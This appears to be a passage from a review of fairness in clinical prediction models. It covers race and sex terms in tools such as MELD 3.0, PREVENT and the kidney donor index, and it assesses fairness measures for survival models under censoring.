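Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each predicting a different outcome without using race. For each model, the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest predictions in data held back from training.

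| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost almost doubles the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounts for 4.4 percentage points less of the total cost but 4.3 points more of the illness. The programme's purpose was to find people with complex health needs, so the cost model was both less fair and less accurate at its real task. Fairness and accuracy seem to conflict here only when accuracy is measured by cost, which was a stand-in for health needs.

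Some conflict remains because the programme is also supposed to save money. Predicting avoidable cost is a reasonable compromise. Compared with the total-cost model, the avoidable-cost model selects patients who account for more of the avoidable cost and more of the illness, and it selects about 50% more Black patients.

In the study's larger headline figure, correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict. It also swapped patients in only one direction, whereas a real model would rank everyone by predicted illness. The 26.7% figure is therefore a better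 guide to what a developer could achieve.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to predict a mixture of health and cost, using the same predictors, training process and kind of model, with no fairness penalty. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' judgement had reduced the disparity much less. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

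### A term for sex in the liver score

MELD, the score that ranks candidates for donated livers, is a regression formula that predicts three-month survival. Under MELD-Na, the version used until 2023, women were less likely than men to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. One cause was the score's use of creatinine, a substance in the blood, to judge kidney function. At the same creatinine level, a woman's kidneys usually work less well than a man's, so the score understated women's risk by up to 2.4 points.

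The revised score, MELD 3.0, came into use in July 2023 and adds 1.33 points to every woman's score. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) lists the other changes: the formula now includes albumin (a protein made by the liver), caps creatinine at 3.0 mg/dL, and has new weights and two new interactions between blood tests.

MELD 3.0 ranks patients by risk only slightly better than MELD-Na. *The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease 3.0*, a critical letter to the journal that published the new score, gives C-indexes of 0.869 for MELD 3.0 and 0.862 for MELD-Na. In *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, MELD 3.0 predicted deaths within 90 days better than MELD-Na, overall and in each sex, but the difference could be due to chance.

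Every woman gets the same 1.33 points, so the sex term moves women up relative to men but cannot improve the ranking among women or among men. The term is the right size if a woman and a man with the same score face the same risk, which is a matter of calibration. The C-index is a poor check on calibration, and Di Napoli and colleagues complain that it was the only performance measure reported for the new model.

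Three comparisons show what happened to patients. UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025) summarises a study by several hospitals that compared the year before the change with the year after. The study excluded patients who had special exceptions when they joined the list. AASLD's *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women* describes results presented at a liver-disease conference. Di Napoli and colleagues used the national transplant registry.

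| Measure | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant within 90 days (UPMC) | 46.0% | 50.6% | 51.7% | 53.8% |
| Survival at 90 days (UPMC) | 91.5% | 92.1% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| Died or became too sick for a transplant (AASLD) | 14.4% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 7.7% |
| Survival at 180 days (Di Napoli and colleagues) | 92.9% | 92.3% | 93.9% | 92.8% |

Women's access to transplants improved. The gap between men and women in 90-day transplant rates narrowed from 5.7 to 3.2 percentage points, and the gap in 90-day survival narrowed from 2.1 to 1.1. In the conference results, men and women received livers from deceased donors at equal rates after the change.

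Di Napoli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that MELD 3.0 failed, because women still had worse survival than men. The gap shrank by about half in their data, but only because men's survival fell more than women's, and the change in the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. They also report that women's hazard of death was 16% higher than men's, but that figure is an average over the periods before and after MELD 3.0, so it can't show whether the new score helped.

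The comparisons also differ in how they treat patients who leave the list. The conference results count becoming too ill for surgery as a bad outcome. Di Napoli and colleagues censored such patients on the day they left, which assumes that their prospects were like those of the patients who stayed. Censoring them could hide some of the new score's benefit if it mainly prevented women from becoming too ill.

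None of these results isolates the effect of the 1.33 points. New technology increased the supply of usable livers over the same period, and fewer men also died or became too sick. A simulation by the score's developers had predicted slightly fewer total deaths, 7,788 instead of 7,850.

Women also still had to be sicker than men to get a liver. Among patients without exceptions, the median score at transplant was 29 for women and 26 for men. Body size is one likely reason, since many donated livers are too large for a small patient. Earlier research had found higher death rates among women on the waiting list who were shorter than 166 cm. The developers considered a term for height but chose sex because its effect seemed larger and more consistent. As a result, the formula gives extra points to tall women but not to short men. Because the formula is short, critics can propose precise changes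 to it, such as one or two more points for the shortest 8% of women.

### Heart-risk equations without race

The PREVENT regression equations, which do not use race, replaced the race-specific Pooled Cohort Equations. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* describes how the American Heart Association built PREVENT from the 1992–2022 records of 3.2 million adults, of whom about 13% were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian. The equations also include kidney function, and doctors can add an index of neighbourhood deprivation.

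The change did not noticeably reduce ranking ability. *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* compared the two tools in 298,276 patients aged 40 to 79 and found similar C-indices in every racial and ethnic group. Calibration improved in every group. The older equations had substantially overstated risk in all of them, with calibration slopes well below 1, meaning that observed risk rose less than predicted risk. PREVENT's slopes were closer to 1, and most were statistically indistinguishable from 1.

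Dropping race is unlikely to have caused this improvement. The older equations overstated risk for White patients as well as Black patients, which suggests that their data, from cohort studies that began decades ago, were out of date. To measure any loss of accuracy from omitting race, researchers would have to fit PREVENT with and without it on the same patients.

A slope close to 1 can also coexist with predictions that are too high or too low on average. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* reports the ratio of predicted to observed risk for all cardiovascular disease, including heart failure:

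| Group | Predicted ÷ observed risk | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.84 | 0.764 |
| Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander | 0.86 | 0.757 |
| Asian, all | 1.18 | 0.773 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.04 | 0.755 |
| Filipino | 1.06 | 0.760 |
| Chinese | 1.29 | 0.806 |
| Korean | 1.39 | 0.748 |

If these errors are the same at every level of risk, a prediction of 10% means a real risk of about 11.9% for a White patient and 7.2% for a Korean patient. The race categories in the older equations would not have corrected these errors, because they distinguished only Black patients from White ones. A single category for Asian patients would also be too coarse, since the equations are nearly accurate for Southeast Asian patients but substantially overestimate risk for Korean patients.

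### The kidney donor index

The Kidney Donor Risk Index uses ten facts about the donor to estimate how quickly a transplanted kidney is likely to fail. The American transplant network converts the index to a percentile and uses it to match longer-lasting kidneys with patients expected to live longer. The original index came from transplants performed between 1995 and 2005. *An external validation of the Kidney Donor Risk Index* reports that the original coefficient for a Black donor was 0.179, which multiplies the hazard of failure by exp(0.179) = 1.20.

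On 31 October 2024, the network removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the calculation. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring* explains that race is an imprecise proxy for genetic differences, and that antiviral drugs now make transplants from donors with hepatitis C about as successful as others. The developers also refitted the formula to transplants from 2018 to 2021.

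The genetic difference involves a gene called APOL1. According to *The APOL1 gene and kidney transplantation*, only kidneys from donors of African ancestry who carry two risk variants of this gene do worse. Suppose 15% of Black donors carry two variants and their kidneys fail at 2.33 times the usual rate, while kidneys from the other 85% fail at the usual rate. The average rate is then 0.15 × 2.33 + 0.85 = 1.20 times the usual rate, which matches the race coefficient. But the coefficient overstates the risk for 85% of these kidneys and greatly understates it for the other 15%.

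Removing race seems to have reduced predictive power only slightly. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* reviews earlier studies and reports that the index predicted about equally well with race, without it, or with the APOL1 genotype in its place. Calibration may be a bigger problem. *Assessing Deceased-Donor Kidneys Through Posttransplant Survival Prediction Algorithms* says the revision exposed calibration problems in an index whose accuracy was already modest. Removing race is not necessarily the cause, since the hepatitis C term and the data changed too.

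British transplant data leave the size of the race effect uncertain. When researchers refitted the original index to those data, the coefficient for Black donors rose to 0.409. But only 1.1% of the donors were Black, and the 95% interval ran from −0.017 to 0.835, a range that includes both no effect and more than double the hazard.

### Four ways to handle race in one Cox model

These revisions also brought in new data and other new predictors, so the effect of removing race or adding sex cannot be separated from theirs. None of the before-and-after comparisons tested a black box alongside the old and new formulas, so they do not show whether one would have done better.

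Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, dealt with the first problem by changing only how the model used race. They studied 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer and predicted whether the cancer would return within three years. It returned in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

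All four models were Cox models. One omitted race and ethnicity. Another included them and let their effect vary with cancer stage. A third let them change the effect of every other predictor, and the fourth was fitted separately to each racial and ethnic group. The error rates in the table assume that doctors offer closer follow-up to patients whose predicted risk of recurrence is at least 5%. This threshold is low because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

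| Measure and model | All | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC: race omitted | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| AUROC: race included | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUROC: all interactions | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| AUROC: separate models | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Recurrences missed: race omitted | 7.2% | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
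| Recurrences missed: race included | 7.3% | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Recurrences missed: all interactions | 8.6% | 8.1% | 8.5% | 10.2% | 7.6% |
| Recurrences missed: separate models | 8.5% | 8.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| False positive rate: race omitted | 68.2% | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate: race included | 69.9% | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| False positive rate: all interactions | 68.6% | 63.7% | 64.6% | 82.6% | 70.6% |
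| False positive rate: separate models | 68.7% | 61.6% | 69.0% | 85.7% | 70.6% |

The clearest benefit of including race was better calibration for Black patients. Without race, the model's calibration slope for Black patients was 1.51, meaning it overstated risk for low-risk patients and understated it for high-risk ones. With race, the slope was 1.09.

Including race also changed whose recurrences the model missed. It raised predictions in the three groups with higher recurrence rates and lowered them for White patients. Each group's size and recurrence rate suggest that the model would miss about ten more recurrences among White patients and about ten fewer among everyone else, so the total would hardly change. The largest difference in false positive rates between groups rose from about 6 to 18 percentage points. This is the conflict that theory predicts when event rates differ.

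Khor and colleagues also count the smaller gap in AUROC between groups as a gain in fairness, but the gap shrank through levelling down. The AUROC for Black patients, the best-served group, fell from 0.79 to 0.76, and no other group's rose. The change could also be due to chance.

Both of the more flexible models had a lower AUROC in every group than the model without race, and the drop was larger for minority patients. The model with all interactions had a calibration slope of only 0.58 for Asian and Pacific Islander patients, a typical sign of overfitting. That group had only 490 patients and roughly 60 recurrences. Separate models made the share of missed recurrences nearly equal across groups, but mostly by missing more of them in White patients.

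Including race did not clearly improve net benefit, which was 65.4% of the highest possible value without race and 64.6% with it. Net benefit rose slightly for Hispanic patients and for Asian and Pacific Islander patients, and fell slightly for White and Black patients. Giving every Hispanic patient closer follow-up would have achieved 67.5% in that group, more than any of the four models. Khor and colleagues are right that omitting race did not make the model fair, but their evidence that including it leads to better decisions is weak.

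### The dispute over race as a predictor

Supporters of including race argue that a model without it can misestimate minority patients' risk. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) identify one way this happens. They used logistic regression to predict the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 69% of them Black. A family history of the disease, a known risk factor, raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no difference among Black participants.

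The likely reason is poor data on family history. Black participants were less likely to report a family history, although they had more cancer, and more likely to say they did not know. If many Black people with affected relatives have no family history on record, the absence of one is weaker evidence of low risk for them. The model without race could not account for this, and it understated Black participants' risk.

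Zink and colleagues added a term for race and an interaction between race and family history. Calibration improved in both groups, but the AUROC rose only from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and stayed about the same for White participants. Adding race had a larger effect on selection, raising Black participants' share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. Based on the study's cancer rates, Black participants had about 72% of the cancers, so the model with race came closer to that share. The results held when Zink and colleagues also accounted for income, education and insurance.

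The diabetes screening example in *Designing equitable algorithms* supports the same side. But the gains from correcting miscalibration are often small, because only patients near the threshold get a different decision. Suppose a model wrongly puts 100 patients with a real risk of 6% just below a 5% threshold. Treating them all would catch 6 events and cause 94 unnecessary treatments. At this threshold, 19 unnecessary treatments cancel out one event caught, so the net gain is about one event. This helps explain how a model can be poorly calibrated for a group and still have nearly the same net benefit.

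People can accept that race terms improve some predictions and still oppose using them. One objection is that race is a social category and a poor proxy for what affects risk. The race term in the kidney index, for example, penalised every Black donor for a genetic risk that only some carry. Doctors may also read a race coefficient as a biological fact when it reflects poverty or worse access to care. A model that builds in such differences can help perpetuate them, especially if a lower score means less care.

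A race term also cannot correct a badly chosen outcome. Black and White patients with the same score from the cost algorithm had nearly the same costs, so adding race would barely have changed the predictions. Black patients would still have been sicker than White patients at every score. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that race adjustments may not help when the recorded outcome is biased or when a model overfits.

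The two sides often have different tools in mind. A race term is easiest to defend when the outcome is sound, the group is large, a higher score brings more help, and nobody has yet measured the real cause of the difference. The colorectal cancer screening model roughly meets these conditions, but the kidney index does not, because a genetic test can replace race. Khor and colleagues also cite cases, such as estimates of kidney function, where researchers replaced race with other measurements without losing accuracy for any group. They describe a race term as a short-term solution that does not address the causes of the disparity.

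A 2024 US federal rule prohibits health-care providers and some other organisations from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The law firm McDermott Will & Emery notes in *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* that the rule covers clinical algorithms as well as artificial intelligence. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the rule that extended its ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 notice lists those parts, which do not include the provision on decision tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force (Federal Register, 2026).

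## Measuring fairness when some outcomes are never observed

Researchers check whether a clinical tool treats groups fairly by comparing its predictions with what later happened to patients. In survival data, some of those outcomes are unknown. Computing a true positive rate, for example, requires knowing which censored patients went on to have the event.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each have a five-year risk of 20%, and half of the events happen in the first two and a half years. Everyone in group A stays under observation. In group B, half of the patients who are still event-free leave at two and a half years, for reasons unrelated to their health.

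| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Known to have the event within five years | 200 | 150 |
| Known to be event-free at five years | 800 | 400 |
| Left at two and a half years | 0 | 450 |
| Apparent risk if researchers drop those who left | 20% | 27% |
| Apparent risk if researchers count them as healthy | 20% | 15% |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate of risk | 20% | 20% |

Suppose the average risk is 20% in both group A and group B, but some patients in group B leave partway through the study, before their outcomes are known. A model that predicts 20% for everyone is right on average in both groups. But it will seem to understate group B's risk if researchers drop the patients who left, and to overstate it if they count those patients as healthy. Zhang, Hernandez-Boussard and Weiss (2023), in *Censored Fairness through Awareness*, note that the standard datasets for testing fairness methods usually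 either omit censored people or don't record that they were censored.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids both errors by multiplying the survival rates of successive periods, each calculated among people still under observation. In group B, 90% survive the first period and 400 of the 450 still observed survive the second, so estimated survival is 0.9 × 400/450 = 80%.

This works only if the patients who leave are like those who stay. Suppose instead that the 450 who left include 80 of the 100 patients who would have had a later event. The Kaplan–Meier risk in group B is then 14%, and a model that correctly predicts 20% would wrongly seem unfair because it appears to overstate the group's risk by 6 points. A model trained on these records would predict 14% and understate the group's risk, but still look well calibrated.

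Rahman and Purushotham (2022), in *Fair and Interpretable Models for Survival Analysis*, show that censoring in one group can change a model's predictions. A neural network trained only on uncensored patients from SEER, an American cancer registry, predicted similar survival curves for all racial groups. When they added censoring to White patients alone, or to the other groups alone, the curves changed considerably. The similar curves in the first test do not show that the groups had similar survival, because every uncensored patient had died during follow-up.

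Deaths from other causes create a related problem. In a study of heart disease, researchers often treat a patient who dies of cancer as censored, as if that patient could still develop heart disease later. *Competing Risks* (2025) reports that this can make risk estimates less accurate for some groups than for others, even when the data are unbiased. Suppose heart disease develops at a rate of 0.02 per year in two groups, while deaths from other causes occur at a rate of 0.02 per year in the first group and 0.08 in the second. Treating those deaths as censoring gives a ten-year risk of 18.1% in both groups. The share who develop heart disease is 16.5% in the first group and 12.6% in the second, where more people die of something else first, so the estimate is 1.6 points too high for the first group and 5.5 points too high for the second.

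Some researchers choose a single time, such as three years, and ask only whether the event happened by then. Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis*, object that this usually gives too favourable a picture unless doctors make their decisions about exactly that period. The choice of time can also change whether predictions appear fair. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) compares how soon people of different races reoffend after getting the same risk rating. It found no detectable difference between racial groups over short follow-up, but among people rated low-risk, a difference became statistically significant after about nine months. That difference may have existed earlier, when there were too few events to detect it.

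### Measures that compare predictions

One way around missing outcomes is to compare only the predictions. Keya, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models*, proposed three measures of this kind: one for individuals, one for groups, and one for groups defined by several attributes at once, such as Black women. All three use the predicted hazard. Rahman and Purushotham adapted the first two to predicted survival, so that they apply to any survival model. Their group measure at time t is

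F(t) = the largest value, over groups a, of |mean S(t|x) in group a − mean S(t|x) in all patients|.

This is demographic parity for survival predictions.

The individual measure asks that similar patients get similar predictions. Each pair of patients i and j adds

max(0, |S(t|xᵢ) − S(t|xⱼ)| − α·D(xᵢ, xⱼ)),

where D is the distance between their records and α converts that distance into a difference in survival. If α·D is 0.05 and the two predictions are 0.90 and 0.80, the pair adds 0.05. The result depends heavily on how the researcher defines distance and sets α. Zhang and colleagues avoid α by using rankings. For each patient, they sort the other patients by similarity of records and again by similarity of predicted hazard, and the score rises as the two orders agree.

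Rahman and Purushotham also propose measures that account for censoring by applying the same formula to pairs in which one patient left the study before the other had the event. For example, a woman who left after two years should get a prediction close to that of a similar woman who had the event in year four. The group version sums over these pairs within each group.

These measures are less informative about censoring than they appear to be. A model's prediction depends only on the patient's record, so two patients with identical records always get the same prediction, however long each stayed in the study. The measures therefore mainly penalise large differences in prediction between similar records. They would not detect the error in group B above, where censoring lowered the predicted risk of the whole group, because they never compare groups.

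### Shrinkage that looks like fairness

A serious weakness of all these measures is that moving every prediction towards the overall average improves them. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives two groups of equal size average predicted five-year survival of 0.80 and 0.70. The overall average is 0.75, so the group measure is 0.05. If a developer then moves every prediction halfway towards 0.75, the group averages become 0.775 and 0.725, and the measure falls to 0.025. The order of the patients stays the same, so the C-index does not change. In a paper that reported only these two figures, the model would appear twice as fair and just as accurate, although its predictions would be less well calibrated.

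The cost is in calibration:

| Patient's real risk | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 10% | 17.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 37.5% |

No prediction can now be lower than 12.5%, so doctors who use a 10% threshold would treat everybody. The average prediction in each group is only 2.5 points off, but the errors for individual patients are much larger.

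The Brier score does get worse, because its expected value is best when the predictions equal the true probabilities. Lillelund and colleagues stress that the C-index lacks this property. But the Brier score can rise only slightly, from 0.165 to 0.171 if the original predictions have a standard deviation of 15 points. A calibration plot shows the problem much more clearly, because observed risk rises by two points for every point of predicted risk.

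Recalibrating the shrunken model would restore the original predictions and the original gap between the groups, so the apparent gain in fairness came entirely from the change in the scale of the predictions.

If the developer moves every prediction all the way to 0.75, the group, individual and censoring-based measures all equal zero, a perfect score, but the model can no longer rank patients. A Cox model's predictions can shrink in a similar way if all its coefficients move towards zero. Halving the coefficients turns a hazard ratio of 4 into 2 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Developers have used these measures as penalties when training Cox models and neural networks, and such a penalty can reward this shrinkage.

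### Measures that compare accuracy

Concordance imparity is the largest difference in C-index between any two groups, and it uses outcomes as well as predictions. In *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, Zhang and Weiss (2022) calculate each group's C-index from every comparable pair of patients that includes a member of that group, even if the other patient belongs to another group.

A model can have low imparity and still rank patients poorly. For example, a model that assigns every patient the same risk gets a score of about 0.5 in each group, so its imparity is near zero. Shrinking a model's predictions does not change its imparity.

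Censoring also makes imparity uncertain. Suppose a group has 1,000 comparable pairs, of which the model ranks 800 correctly, and another 500 pairs whose order is unknown. The true share of pairs ranked correctly could be anywhere from 53% (800/1,500) to 87% (1,300/1,500). Zhang and Weiss (2023), in *Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty*, examine two extremes: every censored patient has the event immediately, or none ever has it. They show that the imparity stays the same if the model ranks the unknown pairs as accurately as the known ones.

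They pair this measure with a test of calibration. Within each group, they sort patients into tenths by predicted risk and compare the average prediction in each tenth with the Kaplan–Meier estimate. They call the model fair if no group's errors are statistically significant. But significance depends on group size, so a small group can pass without good evidence that its predictions are accurate. In a tenth with a predicted risk of 20%, an error of 3 percentage points adds 0.28 to the test statistic if the tenth has 50 patients, and 28 if it has 5,000. A group fails when its total across the tenths exceeds about 17, so the same error can pass in a small minority group and fail in a large majority group. The 2022 version also accepts a model as fair if it is miscalibrated by similar amounts in all groups.

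In *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis*, Thrasher, Kotlowski and colleagues (2026) adapt both measures to neural networks that predict survival curves directly and produce no hazard ratios. They rank two patients by their predicted survival at the time of the earlier event. For calibration, they measure how far a group's average predicted curve is from its Kaplan–Meier curve. They repeat this on 1,000 random samples and report a difference between groups only if its 95% interval excludes zero.

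Thrasher and colleagues tested five networks on records from American Alzheimer's research centres. All five ranked about 86% of pairs correctly overall. The largest gap between racial groups was 15 to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 to 6 points between men and women. Some of the racial gap may be noise, because it is the largest of several differences and some of the groups are small. In some networks, its standard deviation across training runs was also almost 5 points. The calibration measure uses average curves, so it cannot detect errors that cancel out within a group. Thrasher and colleagues also warn that some groups may have dropped out more than others for reasons related to their disease.

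### Ranking patients from different groups

When patients compete for a place in a queue, many comparisons are between members of different groups. Concordance imparity counts each of these pairs once in each group's score, so a wrongly ranked pair lowers both scores without showing which group lost its place.

Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, separate these comparisons with the group-conditional concordance index:

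xCI(a,b) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, Gᵢ = a, Gⱼ = b).

The xCI for groups a and b is the probability that the model ranks two patients correctly when a member of group a has the event before a member of group b. With two groups there are four xCIs, two within groups and two across them. Wang and colleagues prove that the ordinary C-index is the average of these, weighted by the number of comparable pairs of each kind, so rare kinds have little influence on it. If the xCI is 0.50 for 5% of pairs and 0.80 for the rest, the C-index is still 0.785.

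Weights like those in the Brier score, estimated separately for each group, correct for censoring. If 80% of group a and 50% of group b are still under observation at the time of the event, a pair with one patient from each group counts 1/(0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5 times. The correction works even if patients in one group leave the study faster than those in the other, provided that leaving is unrelated to risk within each group.

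Raising every predicted risk in group a makes a model better at ranking pairs of people from different groups when the member of group a has the outcome first, and worse when the other person does. Rankings within each group do not change. Wang and colleagues showed this with Cox models that predict deaths among 7,874 older residents of a Minnesota county. With sex as a predictor, the model correctly ranked 80% of pairs in which a man died before a woman, but only 43% of pairs in which a woman died before a man. Without sex, the figures were 64% and 63%. After they altered two blood measurements to reveal patients' sex, leaving sex out no longer closed the gap, and the figures were 77% and 46%.

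The first case study predicts ten-year stroke risk in Black and White participants from three American studies: Framingham Offspring, MESA and ARIC. It compares a Cox model, a random survival forest and an accelerated failure time model, in which each predictor stretches or shortens the time to the event.

| Model | Both patients Black | Both patients White | Black patient's stroke first, White patient's later | White patient's stroke first, Black patient's later |
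|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.718 | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.622 |
| Random survival forest | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.829 | 0.602 |
| Accelerated failure time | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.746 | 0.570 |

The within-group figures differ by less than 0.04, while the cross-group figures differ by about 0.2. The accelerated failure time model has the smallest cross-group gap, 0.176, but it ranks every kind of pair worse than the other two models do. Wang and colleagues therefore also suggest reporting the lowest xCI, which levelling down cannot improve. The Cox model is best by that standard, 0.02 ahead of the forest.

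The second case study applies the PREVENT heart-risk equations to about 20,000 patients in Truveta, a database of American health records.

| Outcome | Both patients men | Both patients women | Man's event first, woman's later | Woman's event first, man's later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cardiovascular disease | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |
| Heart attack and stroke | 0.698 | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.700 |
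| Heart failure | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.823 |

The PREVENT equations correctly rank a man ahead of a woman more often than the reverse, and Wang and colleagues conclude that women could lose out if doctors used the equations to allocate preventive care. The table supports a different reading, that the gap arises because the equations are better at giving low scores to women whose events come late. When the later event is a man's, the equations for all cardiovascular disease correctly give the other patient the higher score 75.5% of the time if that patient is a woman and 74.5% if that patient is a man. When the later event is a woman's, the figures are 82.5% and 81.5%. The equations therefore rank women with early events correctly at least as often as men with early events when both are compared with the same group of patients.

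The stroke results differ from this pattern. Among patients with early strokes, White patients do worse than Black patients against either kind of competitor, by 8 to 10 points in the Cox model.

Even that does not prove that the stroke models are wrong. In the earlier example with risks of 35% and 5%, the score was calibrated in both groups, and group B had twice as many events as group A. The version of xCI for yes-or-no outcomes is 0.73 within each group. It is 0.88 when the patient with the event is in group B and the other patient is in group A, and 0.59 when the groups are reversed. The concordance imparity is below 0.01. A correct model tends to rank people from the lower-risk group too low when they have the event anyway, which is the same conflict between calibration and equal errors described earlier.

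Wang and colleagues accept that such criteria conflict, and say calibration may matter more when there is enough treatment for everyone. They report no confidence intervals, so small differences, such as the one between the Cox model and the forest, may be due to chance.

### Testing the measures on planted bias

Nobody knows how unfair a model is on real data, so it is hard to tell whether a fairness measure works. Sonabend and colleagues therefore introduced bias themselves, by randomly splitting each of 29 survival datasets into two halves and damaging the data in one half. They either shuffled the predictors of some patients, to imitate poor-quality records, or deleted some patients, to imitate a group with too little data. They then tested random survival forests on each half and compared the results using eight measures. The table shows the average difference between the halves for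 five of these measures.

| Measure | Shuffled: no patients → 90% | Deleted: no patients → 90% |
|---|---|---|
| C-index | 0.034 → 0.138 | 0.032 → 0.116 |
| Integrated Brier score, relative to a model without predictors | 0.054 → 0.113 | 0.047 → 0.117 |
| Observed events ÷ predicted events | 0.028 → 0.036 | 0.028 → 0.270 |
| Log-likelihood for censored data | 0.019 → 0.027 | 0.026 → 0.101 |
| D-calibration | 2.7 → 3.0 | 2.9 → 3.8 |

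The C-index and the Brier score detected both kinds of damage, deletion and shuffling. The ratio of observed to predicted events responded strongly to deletion but barely to shuffling. D-calibration, which checks whether the predicted survival distributions match the data as a whole, did not respond reliably to either.

Sonabend and colleagues conclude that ranking measures seem best at capturing bias, though they note that these measures don't assess calibration. Their conclusion depends on the kinds of bias they introduced. Shuffling the predictors removes the information needed to rank patients but leaves the number of events unchanged, so a model can still predict the right total. If clinics had instead failed to record a random half of one group's events, a model might still have ranked patients well but predicted risks that were far too low. The "disadvantaged" patients were also chosen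 at random, so the experiment had no real differences in risk between groups.

With no planted bias, the two halves differed only by chance, but their C-indices differed by 0.03 on average. A gap of that size between two real groups is therefore weak evidence of unfairness unless the study is large.

### Separating the causes of a survival gap

A gap in survival can have several causes, and causes that act in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a minority group arrives in intensive care sicker than the majority but survives better at each level of illness:

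| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill at admission | 20% | 30% |
| Survival if severely ill | 70% | 76% |
| Survival if less ill | 95% | 96% |
| Overall survival | 90% | 90% |

The overall gap is zero. If minority patients had the majority's survival rate at each level of illness, their overall survival would be 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 95% = 87.5%. Being sicker on arrival therefore lowers their overall survival by 2.5 points, and better survival at each level raises it by the same amount.

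*Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) turns this reasoning into a general method that divides the gap at every point in time into three parts. The indirect part runs through things that group membership may influence, such as illness at admission. The spurious part comes from background differences, such as age, that membership does not cause. The direct part is whatever remains. The method first estimates survival for each combination of group, background and illness, allowing for censoring. It then changes one of these three at a time and recalculates average survival.

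Plečko applied this to 249,958 patients admitted to Australian intensive-care units between January 2023 and July 2024, of whom 10,436 were Indigenous. The survival gap in favour of non-Indigenous patients grew for the first three weeks, then narrowed, and after 80 days was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Each of the three parts affected survival, but together they almost cancelled out. Indigenous patients arrived with more acute and chronic illness, which lowered their survival by almost 3 percentage points at 50 days and by more later. This is a large effect, since fewer than 10% of all patients died. Indigenous patients were also younger on average, which raised their survival, and the direct part raised it too. Comparing only average survival would show almost no gap and miss the effect of their poorer health on arrival.

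The direct part includes every influence missing from the records, so it does not show that hospitals treated Indigenous patients better. Plečko's method assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both group membership and illness or survival. The paper lists genetic differences and living in remote areas as possible exceptions.

Plečko also studied readmission to intensive care, which is harder to analyze because patients who died could not be readmitted and were probably sicker than the rest. The data do not show how closely the risks of death and readmission are linked, so Plečko repeated the analysis with three assumed strengths of the link. The burden of readmission was higher for Indigenous patients, and illness on arrival contributed to the difference, but the size of the direct part remained uncertain.

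### What a comparison of survival models has to report

A comparison should report calibration separately for each group, at the time that matters for treatment. It should include a calibration slope or plot as well as the ratio of predicted to observed risk, because the ratio can miss errors at high and low risk. The shrunken model's group averages, for example, were only 2.5 points off. Estimates of observed risk should account for censoring and deaths from other causes. The size of the errors is more informative than a pass or fail result, which depends on the size of the group.

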